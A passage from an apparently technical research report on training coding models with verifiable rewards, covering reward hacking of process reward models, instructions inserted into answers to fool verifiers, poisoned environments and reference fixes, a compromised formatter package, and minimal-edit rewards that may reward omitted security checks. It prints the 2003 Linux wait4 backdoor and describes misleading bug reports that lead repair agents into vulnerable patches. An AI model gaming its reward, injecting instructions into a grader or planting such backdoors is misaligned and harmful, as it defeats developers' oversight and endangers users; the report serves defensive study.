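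These experiments used supervised training on models of at most 3 billion parameters, and the triggers were in the code the models read. They are good evidence about what different normalizers remove from training text, but weaker evidence about habits a policy picks up from its own rewarded answers. In that setting, an attacker would first have to get the policy to write the unusual loop.

A language model that rewrites code also doesn't meet the earlier definition of a normalizer, because a second pass may change the code again and the new version may not do the same thing as the old one. If the rewriter fixes a bug before grading, the policy earns reward for a program that didn't work. To avoid this, the verifier can run the tests on the original program and use the rewritten copy only to judge style.

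### Rephrasing before scoring

Prose can't be reprinted from a syntax tree the way code can, so the closest thing to a formatter is rephrasing. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used rephrasing to find out why a model's reward had gone up. They studied *process reward models*, language models that score the individual steps of a solution instead of checking the final answer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems, with the score from one process reward model as the only reward.

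On new problems, the average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it. Rephrasing the solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the score to 0.472, so 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395) had come from wording.

The other 57% wasn't real improvement either. The model's accuracy on its training problems never rose above about 4%, so the reward model was also giving credit for flawed mathematics that remained just as convincing after rephrasing. Rephrasing can remove a reward for style, but it can't help a bad grader detect errors.

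A test before training might have missed the problem. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased ordinary solutions, the score from a larger reward model of the same family fell by only 0.02 on average, so a developer could reasonably have concluded that wording didn't matter. Yet reinforcement learning against the smaller reward model found wording that the model scored highly. A test could likewise miss a poisoned reward model that behaves normally on ordinary text but overrates one unusual phrase, and training could then find that phrase.

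In another run, with a reward model that penalizes the first wrong step, the policy learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence received the maximum reward because it made no mathematical claims and so contained no errors. Rephrasing it would have produced another sentence with no mathematical claims.

Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the solutions only after training, as a diagnosis. Rephrasing every answer during training would require an extra model call each time, and the policy could adapt to the rephraser. It might learn which phrases come through unchanged, or include instructions that the rephraser follows. Huang and colleagues found that instructions inserted into answers fooled one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model acting as a verifier 35.2% of the time, so the concern is realistic. It takes much less compute to rephrase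 a few hundred answers at regular intervals and look into any large drop in the score. A large drop shows that wording is earning reward, but not whether anyone intended it.

### The normalizer as a target

A normalizer that processes every answer is an attractive target. The CodeBERT experiment shows that anyone who can set the style rules can spread a trigger instead of removing it. A simpler attack ignores the formatting and exploits the fact that the normalizer is software running on the developer's machines.

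In July 2025, an attacker compromised `eslint-config-prettier`, a widely used package of settings that keeps the code checker ESLint from conflicting with Prettier. The attacker used a phishing email to take over a maintainer's account on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and published several malicious versions. On Windows computers, their installation script tried to run a harmful program file. Comparing formatted output before and after would not have revealed the attack, because it had nothing to do with how code looked. On a training server, a similar installation script might be able to alter rewards or copy model weights.

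Developers can reduce this risk by installing the formatter from a stored copy with a known checksum, turning off installation scripts, and running it without network access or permission to write to the training system. Waiting a few weeks before adopting a new version also helps, because other users may find any problem first.

A developer can catch a formatter that changes what programs do by parsing each program before and after formatting and checking that the syntax trees match. Black does this by default, but the check is more convincing when a separate program does it, because an attacker who controls the formatter also controls its built-in checks. No comparable test exists for a language model that rewrites code, because legitimate rewrites also change the tree. The developer can run both versions on the same tests, but a harmful addition that the tests don't exercise will pass,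 just as one in the original answer would.

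## Can models be trained to make minimal code changes, and what does it cost?

A formatter can standardize a program's layout but leaves extra code in place. When a task starts from an existing program, the developer can also limit how much of that program the model changes. A *minimal diff* is the smallest change that accomplishes the task, and *over-editing* is changing more code than a correct fix requires. If the task had been to fix a bug in version A of the averaging function, the logging code in version C would have been an over-edit. Several groups have trained models to make smaller changes, but they wanted patches that people could review quickly, and none of them tested a poisoned environment.

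### Measuring an edit

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured edits in tokens, which here means the names, operators and punctuation marks in a program. The *token edit distance* d between two versions of a function is the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. If C is the buggy code, G the known minimal fix and M the model's version, the *excess edit distance* is

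E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

An excess of zero means that the model changed as much as the minimal fix did. Suppose the body of the averaging function has the wrong operator:

```python
return sum(xs) * len(xs)
```

This line has ten tokens and the minimal fix replaces one of them, so d(G, C) = 0.1. A model might correct the operator and also add a check for an empty list:

```python
if not xs:
    return 0
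return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

The new version has 16 tokens, and turning the buggy version into it takes one replacement and six insertions. So d(M, C) = 7/16, or about 0.44, and the excess is about 0.34. In a function of 102 tokens, the same change would have an excess of only about 0.055.

The measure agrees well with human judgment. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working patches for ease of review. Where a majority had a preference, it was for the patch with the smaller excess 95% of the time. However, Zhu and colleagues removed comments before measuring. That is reasonable for judging repairs, but it leaves comments unconstrained, because a comment of any length adds nothing to the excess.

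### How much models over-edit

For their benchmark, Zhu and colleagues put one or two small bugs into the reference solution for each of 400 Python problems, for example by changing `<` to `<=`. They kept a bugged program only if it failed the tests. Undoing the bugs is always a valid fix, and in half of the tasks it changes a single token.

One of the bugs needed only a one-line fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including code to validate the input, convert data types, handle missing values and resample a curve. Both fixes passed all five tests. The researchers ran the same task on 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

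The researchers also classified 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, from five leading models. A repair could belong to several categories.

| Unnecessary change | Share of repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | Parsing several input types when one condition was wrong |
| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | Replacing a short count with new dictionaries and loops |
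| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | Writing one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Added features | 23.6% | Adding a legend, a grid and extra points to a plot |
| Backup resources | 3.2% | Adding a hard-coded word list |

The third row matters most for poisoning. About a third of these patches changed what the program produced or did, and the tests still passed. This share is approximate because GPT-5.5 assigned the labels, and five models that labeled a separate sample agreed only moderately on this category.

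Zhu and colleagues added the instruction "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request. The excess fell in all 50 model settings, from an average of 0.195 to 0.131, and the average pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, the excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159, still about twice that of Claude Opus 4.7 without the instruction.

Instructions were less dependable in other tests. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) tested nine models with instructions to make minimal edits. GPT-5.1-Codex passed 76% of the tasks, but only 40% of the lines it edited needed changing. In *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), asking for minimal changes lowered GPT-4's pass rate on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, from 69.5% to 56.0%.

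An instruction also works only while it is in the prompt, and in a poisoned environment the attacker may write the prompt. A developer who wants a model to make small edits without being told to has to reward them during training.

### What rewarding only correctness does

Ordinary RLVR seems to make over-editing worse. Ke and colleagues trained Qwen models to repair code with a reward for correctness alone, and the number of changed lines eventually rose above 60% of the original program's length.

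*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose average edit on training tasks grew from 3.9 lines to 8.3. When asked to fix 1,512 programs that had no bugs, the model left 30.6% of them unchanged before training and 19.3% afterwards, although it had never been given a correct program in training.

The results on new bugs were less clear. The average edit shrank from 15.3 lines to 13.8, but the share of edited lines that the fix needed fell from 36% to 30%.

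Nobody has fully explained why the edits grow. In the untrained model, smaller edits passed slightly more often than larger ones, with a correlation of 0.13. By the earlier formula for the expected push, training should have made edits a little smaller, at least at first. Zhan and colleagues report that edit size and pass rate rose and fell together early in training, so rewriting may become a better way to pass as the model improves.

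### Subtracting the excess

Zhu and colleagues trained a model with a reward that depends on both the tests and the size of the edit:

reward = 0.1 − E if the fix passes  
reward = −0.2 if it fails

A passing fix with an excess of 0.05 gets 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, while one with an excess of 0.35 gets 0.1 − 0.35 = −0.25. Any passing fix with an excess above 0.3 gets less than a wrong answer. Adding the empty-list check to the one-line function above puts the excess over that threshold, so a correct fix that includes the check would get about −0.24, even though the check prevents a crash.

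Suppose a group of eight answers has two small correct fixes, two bulky correct ones and four wrong ones. The training software subtracts the mean reward, which is −0.15:

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, excess 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.20 |
| Correct, excess 0.35 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| Wrong | −0.20 | −0.05 |

Training discourages the bulky correct fixes twice as strongly as the wrong answers. If the group had four bulky correct fixes, four wrong answers and no small fixes, the wrong answers would get +0.025 and the correct fixes −0.025, so training would favor the wrong answers.

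Rewarding small edits did not lower the pass rate in the experiment, probably because every bug had a tiny fix that the model could often find. Reinforcement learning with correctness as the only reward gave a pass rate of 73.5% and an excess of 0.189. Rewarding both correctness and small edits gave 78.2% and 0.050. Without the correctness term, the pass rate was still 77.5%, which Zhu and colleagues attribute largely to their tasks, where the correct answer was always a small edit. The reward for small edits might do much worse on bugs that need large fixes.

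They compared this method with three others, all starting from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 4,141 buggy programs. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the known minimal fixes. A second version trained it to imitate its own passing repairs, using those with the smallest edits. Preference training (DPO) trained it to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest. The table shows each method's results on the bug types used in training and on 20 new ones, along with scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of general programming on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

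| Training method | Pass rate, familiar bug types | Pass rate, new bug types | Excess, new bug types | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating minimal fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitating the model's own small fixes | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Training the model to imitate minimal fixes mostly taught it to undo particular bugs. On new types of bugs, fewer than half of its repairs passed, and its low figure for excess editing covers only those. Reinforcement learning was the only method that didn't reduce general programming ability, and its edits were about half as large as those from preference training.

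The models also made smaller edits when fixing real Java bugs, although they had been trained only on artificial Python bugs. On Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects, the 4-billion-parameter model's average edit fell from 52 tokens to 35, and its pass rate fell from 7.4% to 7.0%. A 14-billion-parameter model also made smaller edits, and its pass rate fell from 14.9% to 14.5%. Both models fixed so few bugs that these results are weak evidence about whether training for smaller edits would hurt performance on difficult repairs.

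### Keeping correct fixes above wrong ones

Ke and colleagues designed a reward that needs no reference fix and never ranks a correct fix below a wrong one. A wrong answer gets 0, and a correct one gets 1 minus a small penalty that grows with the size of its edit relative to the other correct answers in the group. The penalty applies only if enough of the group passes, for example 80%. In their best Python run, the penalty could not exceed 0.05, so every correct fix earned at least 0.95.

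The penalty can still be strong after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If all eight answers pass, four with small edits and four with large ones, their rewards are about 0.987 and 0.963, but their advantages are +1 and −1. If instead four answers have small correct edits, three have large correct edits and one is wrong, the advantages are +0.41, +0.34 and −2.64. Edit size therefore matters much more once the model has mastered a task than while it is still making mistakes.

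In the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a fix is "precise" if it passes the tests and changes no more lines than the reference fix.

| Training | Python: passes | Python: precise | Verilog: passes | Verilog: precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Edit-aware reward | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

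The settings need care because a lower threshold (50%) and a higher maximum penalty (0.2) reduced the Python pass rate to 85.1%, which is lower than before training.

Zhan and colleagues tested the same reward on other models. Compared with training for correctness alone, the pass rate was lower at 4 billion parameters (53.3% versus 55.1%) and 9 billion (59.3% versus 63.9%), but higher at 27 billion (77.3% versus 76.3%). The differences for the smallest and largest models could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the lower pass rates to the weak correlation between edit size and correctness, which means that rewarding small edits does little to help the model find the bug.

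Their alternative, PreciseCoder, checks whether each edit helps fix a bug. It starts from the reference fix, replaces the part that repairs one bug with the model's edit for that bug, and runs the tests. If the tests pass, it looks for the smallest part of the model's edit that still works. Lines outside that part get no credit. The reward gives a weight of two thirds to the test result and one third to a score for these verified edits. PreciseCoder scales these two components separately so that a passing fix always has a larger advantage than a failing one.

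With this reward, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models changed an average of three lines per task. After training for correctness alone, they changed 13.8 and 11.9 lines, with about the same pass rates. Training used only single-line bugs, but the 9-billion-parameter model also improved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects. It resolved 32.7% of them, compared with 28.1% after training for correctness alone and 27.1% with Ke's reward. When given a correct program to fix, the model still changed it about half the time.

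### Scaling the penalty to the task

The rewards so far concern bug repair. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, used changes from real Rust projects, including new behavior, so a fixed idea of "small" would not have worked. They compared the size of the model's edit with the size of the developer's own. Size here is the number of changed characters plus one, multiplied by the number of changed lines plus one. The reward is the product of two parts:

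similarity = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × model's size / developer's size)  
execution = 0.2 if the code builds + 0.4 × old tests passed + 0.4 × new tests passed

The last two terms use the share of tests passed. "Old tests" are those the code passed before the edit, and "new tests" are those it failed.

A fully correct edit the same size as the developer's gets a reward of 1/1.33, or about 0.75. If the model changes nothing and the code still builds, it gets a nearly perfect similarity score and 0.6 for execution, so its reward is about 0.6. A correct edit gets less than that once it is more than about twice the developer's size. Size is characters multiplied by lines, so an edit with 42% more of each reaches that point.

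Training made the edits of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, roughly half as large. The share of its edits that passed every test rose from 12.4% to 20.9% on code written by Claude Haiku 4.5, but fell from 24.1% to 20.3% on code Olmo itself had written. The second comparison had only 79 tasks.

The trained model also returned the code unchanged in 19.9% of cases, sometimes because it failed to make the requested change. In one task, the model had to replace an old error type with a new one throughout a function. The untrained model did so, while the trained model kept the old type and made a different, unrequested change. The unchanged code usually didn't build either, because the rest of the project had changed, so returning it wasn't simply a way to earn the 0.6.

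### Rewarding similarity to a reference patch

Another way to discourage extra code is to reward the model for reproducing a particular patch. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) uses the patch that human developers merged into the project. The reward is the text similarity between the model's patch and the merged one, from 0 to 1, or −1 if the model's output has the wrong format. Computing the reward doesn't require running the code, so the method works for projects that are hard to build or test.

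Such a reward can score a wrong patch higher than a correct one. Suppose the merged patch contains the line `return total / len(xs)`. If the training software compares only that line, character by character, the wrong line `return total * len(xs)` scores 0.95, while the correct alternative `return statistics.mean(xs)` scores about 0.63.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way nevertheless resolved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, then the best reported result for a model below 100 billion parameters. Its scores on mathematics and general programming also rose. Merged patches are mostly correct, so a patch that resembles one more closely is usually closer to a working fix.

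Wei and colleagues also tried the strictest version, in which only an exact copy of the merged patch earned reward. This would leave the model almost no unchecked choices in the patch. The average reward was still about zero at the end of training, because real patches vary too much for a model to guess one exactly. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from, but it also lets patches with extra code earn reward.

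*PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reference fixes in supervised training. Software compares each buggy program with its fix to find the tokens that appear in both. During training, a mistake on one of these tokens counts twice as much as other mistakes, so the model learns to copy the code that should stay. For a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on Defects4J, double weight raised the pass rate from 8.3% to 10.1% and cut the average edit from 111 characters to 81. With quadruple weight, the pass rate fell to 8.2% and the edits grew again. Imitation can therefore teach small edits that carry over to real bugs, despite the poor result in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. PAFT's human-written fixes were more varied than reversals of artificial bugs.

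If whoever supplies the environment also supplies the reference fix, these methods differ in how much a tampered reference can do.

| Method | Can a correct fix earn less than a wrong or missing one? | Effect of adding harmful code to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes, if its excess is above 0.3 | The model may add that much code of any kind |
| Ke and colleagues | No | None, because training uses no reference |
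| Zhan and colleagues | No | Copying lines that no test needs still lowers the reward |
| Zhong and colleagues | Yes, at about twice the developer's size | The model may make larger edits of any kind |
| Wei and colleagues | Yes, since no tests run | Copying the harmful code raises the reward |
| Yang and colleagues | Not applicable, since training imitates the fix | The model learns to write the harmful code |

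These effects follow from the formulas, but nobody has tested whether they occur. They also depend on nobody having rigged the tests. A supplier who controls the tests can make the harmful lines necessary for passing, and then even PreciseCoder's check would reward them.

### A penalty or a limit?

All of these rewards use soft penalties, which discourage large edits without ruling them out. A developer could set a hard limit and reject every patch that changes more than a certain number of lines or touches files outside a list. None of these groups trained a model that way. In the closest test, Zhu and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to stay within a budget of three lines, but no software enforced it. The excess fell from 0.123 to 0.024, and the pass rate hardly changed.

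The difference matters when the verifier is poisoned. Suppose it passes a fix only if the fix contains an unnecessary block of code, which adds an excess of 0.25. Under Zhu's reward, the fix with the block gets −0.15 and the clean fix gets −0.2, so the model learns to add the block. With a hard limit too small for the block, the limit would reject the fix with the block and the verifier would reject the clean fix, so neither would pass. As in the earlier example with quotation marks, the zero pass rate would probably alert the developer. A harmful addition small enough to fit within the limit would still pass.

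Choosing the limit is difficult because correct fixes vary in size. In the 1,535 pairs of buggy and corrected programs that Yang and colleagues used for training, a limit of 10 added and deleted lines would exclude about half of the corrections, and a limit of 20 would exclude 29%. A limit of 50 would exclude only 5%, but it would allow an addition nearly as large as GPT-5.4's 60 lines. The developer could instead set the limit for each task, say at one and a half times the size of the reference fix. Ke and colleagues use thresholds of this kind to evaluate models. A per-task limit works as a defense only if the attacker can't enlarge the reference fix.

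A limit on lines is also easy to evade by writing long lines. Formatting the code before counting lines would help, as would counting tokens instead. Comments should also count toward the limit, unless the software removes them from the final patch.

Limits on files are simpler to enforce, because every patch lists the files it changes. A developer can protect the tests, the build settings and the list of outside packages without deciding how long a fix should be. Training data can also influence which files a model edits. In early experiments, Wei and colleagues showed the model only the files that the software's developers had changed for each task, and the model learned to edit every file it saw. They then added related files that needed no changes.

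A strict limit on changed lines has the same cold-start problem as other kinds of rejection. A model that changes 15 lines on average would rarely get any reward under a three-line limit. The developer could start with a soft penalty and impose the limit once most edits fall within it.

### Work that needs a larger change

A minimal-change rule makes no sense for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) if tests are the only measure of success, because the tests already pass and the smallest passing edit is no edit. Zhu and colleagues exclude refactoring and new features from their study because broad changes are intentional there. Scaling the penalty to a developer's edit, as CROCODIL does, allows the larger edits that new features need, but the skipped renaming shows that the penalty can still lead a model to omit a necessary change.

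A small patch can also stop a symptom without fixing its cause. Suppose a parser returns nothing for blank lines and a function that uses it crashes. A one-line check in that function stops the crash. Correcting the parser takes six lines but also protects every other function that uses it. If the tests cover only the function that crashed, both patches pass and a size penalty favors the check. Artificial bugs can't reveal this problem because undoing the bug removes both the cause and the symptom. PreciseCoder's improvement on SWE-bench Verified is some reassurance, but a patch that fixes only the symptom can pass those tests too.

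Some larger patches are different solutions. In a check for Zhu and colleagues, one annotator examined 100 working repairs with a high excess and reached a clear verdict on 96, of which 17 were valid alternative fixes with no unnecessary edits. Wei and colleagues warn that rewarding similarity to one patch may keep a model from exploring solutions that work equally well.

Ke and colleagues found signs of such a loss in a 3-billion-parameter model. Before training, it solved 53.8% of the Python tasks with one attempt and 86.5% with ten. After training with the edit-aware reward, it solved 79.1% with one and 81.1% with ten. Training for correctness alone gave 80.5% and 88.4%. The edit-aware model was more reliable than before training, but extra attempts hardly helped, which suggests that it kept producing much the same fix. The 7-billion-parameter model's success with ten attempts hardly changed.

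A defender wants a minimal-change rule to reduce variety somewhat. But the rule also discourages the model from removing code that is already in the program, even if that code is harmful. If the supplier of an environment puts the logging code from version C into the sample files, a model that removes it makes a larger edit and gets a lower reward than one that leaves it alone. Training then teaches the model to work around suspicious code. A developer who uses these rewards would have to check the starting files separately and exempt the removal of unsafe code from the penalty.

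## What harm fits inside a small code change?

A minimal-change rule leaves little room for an added block of logging code. It protects much less against harm that takes only a character or two, and it may encourage harmful omissions.

### The Linux backdoor attempt of 2003

In November 2003, someone tried to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel's developers kept the master copy of the code in a system called BitKeeper and a duplicate in another system, CVS. According to Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), the intruder apparently broke into the CVS server and added two lines to `wait4`, a function that programs use to wait for something to happen:

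```c
if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
    retval = -EINVAL;
```

The lines look like a routine check that returns an error when a program calls the function with an invalid combination of options. But in C, `==` compares two values, while `=` assigns one. The second condition therefore sets the user's ID to 0, which is the root account's ID, instead of testing whether it is 0. The assignment has the value 0, which C treats as false, so the error line never runs. Any program that used that combination of options would have gained root's complete control of the machine.

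The backdoor has 25 tokens, the same number as a legitimate check written with `==`. A reward based on token edit distance would score them equally, and one based on character count would score the backdoor slightly higher. A formatter would change neither. Ordinary tests would probably pass too, because normal programs have no reason to use that combination.

A more specific style rule could have stopped this trick. Some readers of the Freedom to Tinker article recommend writing the constant first, as in `0 == current->uid`, because the mistaken version, `0 = current->uid`, doesn't compile. But an attacker who knew the rule could make a different one-token change, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, and no style rule can ban either operator.

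The developers caught the backdoor because they knew what the file was supposed to contain. McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem*, reported that a file check run after a transfer had flagged it. The change also lacked the usual link to a record of its approval. Reading the code was less reliable. McVoy admitted to missing the single equals sign until other developers pointed it out, even though the change was only two lines long and already known to be unauthorized.

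A developer can use the same kind of check on a training environment by comparing its sample projects and reference fixes with the public originals. The check doesn't work on the model's answers because they have no approved original.

### Hypocrite commits

In 2021, kernel developers learned that researchers at the University of Minnesota had deliberately sent them flawed patches. The researchers called these *hypocrite commits*, meaning patches that look like useful fixes but introduce a vulnerability. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports that they sent five patches from two false accounts.

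The kernel community responded mainly by investigating the source of the patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, banned the university from contributing and planned to undo all its earlier patches. Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter* reports that the vast majority of those turned out to be in good faith. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board asked the researchers to disclose the buggy patches and withdraw their paper, and the researchers apologized. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that the board's review found that none of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel.

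That result is mildly reassuring, but five patches are too few to show how often such a patch would get through. Banning a source is also harder when the source is a coding model that a company uses every day.

### Patches that work but aren't secure

Coding agents often write vulnerable patches without any attacker's help. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests from real Python projects. A human developer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability that was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature, asked an agent to write it again, and ran separate tests for function and security. The agents received only a general reminder to consider security.

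The table includes later results on the same benchmark from *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) and from two reports by the security company Endor Labs, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) and *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026).

| Agent and model | Passes functional tests | Also passes security tests | Share of working patches that fail security tests |
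|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | 28.5% | 69% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

Endor Labs leaves out tasks whose security tests it considers too strict and doesn't count solutions that a model remembered from training, so its figures are not exactly comparable with the others. Even so, more than half of the working patches from the best system in the table failed the security tests.

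An attacker can make vulnerable patches more common through the text of a task. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) describes misleading bug reports that led agents to fix the bug but also introduce a vulnerability. At worst, 91% of the correct patches were vulnerable, compared with less than 20% under earlier attacks. The experiment tested agents that were already trained, but in an RLVR environment with only functional tests, those patches would have earned the full reward.

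### Does a smaller patch carry less risk?

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) provide the best evidence on patch size in *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, which examines patches for more than 20,000 issues in Python projects. They counted a new vulnerability only if at least two of three code-scanning tools flagged the same file and a person confirmed the problem. Llama 3.3 introduced 135 vulnerabilities, compared with 12 by human developers fixing the same issues.

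Llama's vulnerable patches touched more files on average than its patches in general (1.72 against 1.25) but contained fewer lines (1,740 against 2,218). The line counts are a poor guide to the size of the edits, because the researchers had Llama write out complete files. Vulnerable patches from all four agents they tested also touched more files than average. SWE-agent's vulnerable patches were longer than average and the other three agents' were shorter, although three of the four agents had no more than four vulnerable patches each.

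These results support limiting the number of files more than limiting the number of lines. They don't prove that touching more files causes vulnerabilities, because harder tasks may require both more files and riskier code.

A size limit could prevent the largest patches. One patch from the agent OpenHands exceeded 500,000 lines. For one vulnerability in *SEC-bench* (2025), OpenHands changed about 7,000 lines, while two other agents changed fewer than ten.

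A small edit can also preserve protections that a rewrite would lose. In one case from Sajadi and colleagues, the web framework Django was putting a sorting keyword in the wrong part of a database query. The human developer removed the sorting instruction in a few lines. OpenHands instead bypassed Django's database layer and assembled the query by hand, inserting field names directly into it. This could fix the bug, but it let a malicious field name change the query. A strict size limit would probably have excluded the rewrite.

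### Does a smaller patch get a better review?

A smaller patch gives a reviewer less to read and an attacker less unrelated code to hide a change in. A reader commenting on *An attempt to backdoor the kernel* (2003), an article on the news site LWN, suggested that an innocent developer working from the altered copy could have sent the Linux backdoor's two lines to Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, in a batch of similar changes. The reader thought the lines would probably have been accepted.

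Reviewing agents' patches is also expensive. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026), Endor Labs puts the cost of generating each verified secure fix with Claude Fable 5.1 at about $10. The same run created roughly $7,800 worth of human review, because nobody could tell which patches were secure without reading them all. Endor Labs sells security products, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

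When Zhu and colleagues had developers compare patches, the developers overwhelmingly found the smaller ones easier to review. But they weren't asked to find hidden flaws, so the study doesn't show whether reviewers find more flaws in smaller patches. A direct test would put the same flaw in patches of different sizes and count how many reviewers noticed it. Nobody seems to have published such a test for patches written by AI. McVoy's oversight suggests that even an expert can miss a flaw in a two-line patch.

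### Harm by omission

A harmful addition, such as the logging code in version C of the averaging function, makes an edit larger, but a harmful omission requires no edit because it only leaves out a step that the program needs to be safe.

One SusVibes task is to implement Django's password check. The secure version performs a dummy calculation when an account has no usable password, so the response always takes about the same time. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in SWE-agent, wrote a version that returns immediately in that case. An attacker can time the responses to find out which usernames exist. The function still gives the right answer for every password, so the functional tests pass.

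*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) measured how common omissions are. The researchers tested seven agent systems on writing secure code or repairing known vulnerabilities. In 170 of the 1,030 usable runs, the code passed the available functional checks but had a confirmed security flaw.

| What went wrong | Number of runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent left out a necessary protection | 82 | 48.2% |
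| The agent added a new vulnerability | 52 | 30.6% |
| The agent added a protection that was too weak | 36 | 21.2% |

The most common failure, with 42 cases, was keeping a dangerous function call that was already in the code. Some systems had a separate reviewer agent, but it didn't stop the flaw in the confirmed cases. All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, so the counts may not apply to current models. The tasks also called for security work, which creates many opportunities to leave out a protection.

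New vulnerabilities sometimes appeared in configuration files, build scripts and test code that the agents generated along the way. A limit on files could prevent some of those, but it would not prevent any of the 82 omissions.

Other flaws depend on the order of the code. In one of Compagna's examples, a tool removes dangerous markup from web pages and converts unusual characters into standard ones. The original code converted the characters last, which could turn harmless-looking text into dangerous markup. The fix moved six lines so that the conversion came first. In another, a compiler had to copy a list's contents before storing its new length. When a model writes such code from scratch, the safe and unsafe versions are the same size.

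| Kind of harm | Size compared with a safe patch | Effect of rewarding small edits |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code that leaks data | Larger | Discourages it |
| An assignment in place of a comparison | Same | None |
| Two steps in the wrong order | Same | None |
| A missing security check | Smaller | Encourages it |

### A reward for leaving out protection

The last row of the table suggests that rewarding small edits could discourage models from adding security checks. In the over-edited repairs that Zhu and colleagues classified, the most common unnecessary change was adding checks and fallbacks. "Unnecessary" here means that no test needed the code, so a security check that no test covers would also count as unnecessary.

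The reference patches in SusVibes average 175 lines, and the security fixes within them average 29.9. As a rough illustration, suppose a secure patch has 175 lines, leaving out the protection reduces it to 145, and the number of characters falls in the same proportion. Both versions pass every functional test. The reward in *CROCODIL*, which compares the size of an edit with the developer's own, gives the secure patch about 0.75 and the insecure one about 0.82. If a group contains four of each, GRPO turns this small difference into an advantage of −1 for the secure patches and +1 for the insecure ones.

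PreciseCoder's reward would have a similar problem because it gives no credit for lines that no test needs. The better it gets at finding such lines, the more reliably it will penalize an untested security check.

An attacker could exploit this by supplying an environment without security tests. Many honest suppliers also omit these tests, so their absence would not look suspicious. The developer's own size penalty would then train the model to leave out protections.

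None of the groups that trained models to make smaller edits appears to have measured security before and after. Zhu and colleagues, for example, report pass rates, edit sizes, code complexity and general programming ability. A fairly simple experiment would be to train two copies of a model, one with a size penalty and one without, and compare them on a benchmark with separate functional and security tests.

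Removing defensive code might reduce security only slightly. Much of this code has little to do with security, such as code that accepts several input formats when the program only ever receives one. Some of it only looks protective. In one of Bai's cases, an agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the unsafe command it was supposed to replace. Removing the length check would have barely reduced security.

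### Rewarding security as well

Telling the model to watch for vulnerabilities helps only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of vulnerability each task involved, the share of patches that passed both sets of tests rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. The share that passed the functional tests fell from 57.0% to 55.4%.

A developer can instead add a security checker to the reward, but the model may learn to satisfy the checker without making its code safer. Le and colleagues saw a similar problem when GPT-5.4 mini repaired its own programs over five rounds, using feedback from one of four checkers. They compared the improvement measured by each checker with the change on hidden tests of function and security.

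| Source of feedback | Reported improvement, in points | Change on hidden tests, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| Language model writing security tests | +11.8 | −1.7 |
| CodeQL, a code-scanning tool | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| FALCON, the researchers' own system | +33.3 | +25.2 |

In FALCON, a language model writes scripts that call a program with hostile inputs. The system runs these scripts in isolation and judges what the program does, first with a crash check and 21 fixed rules, then with a language model if the result is still unclear. When Le and colleagues used FALCON to train two small Qwen models, it did better than a code-scanning reward and a learned reward.

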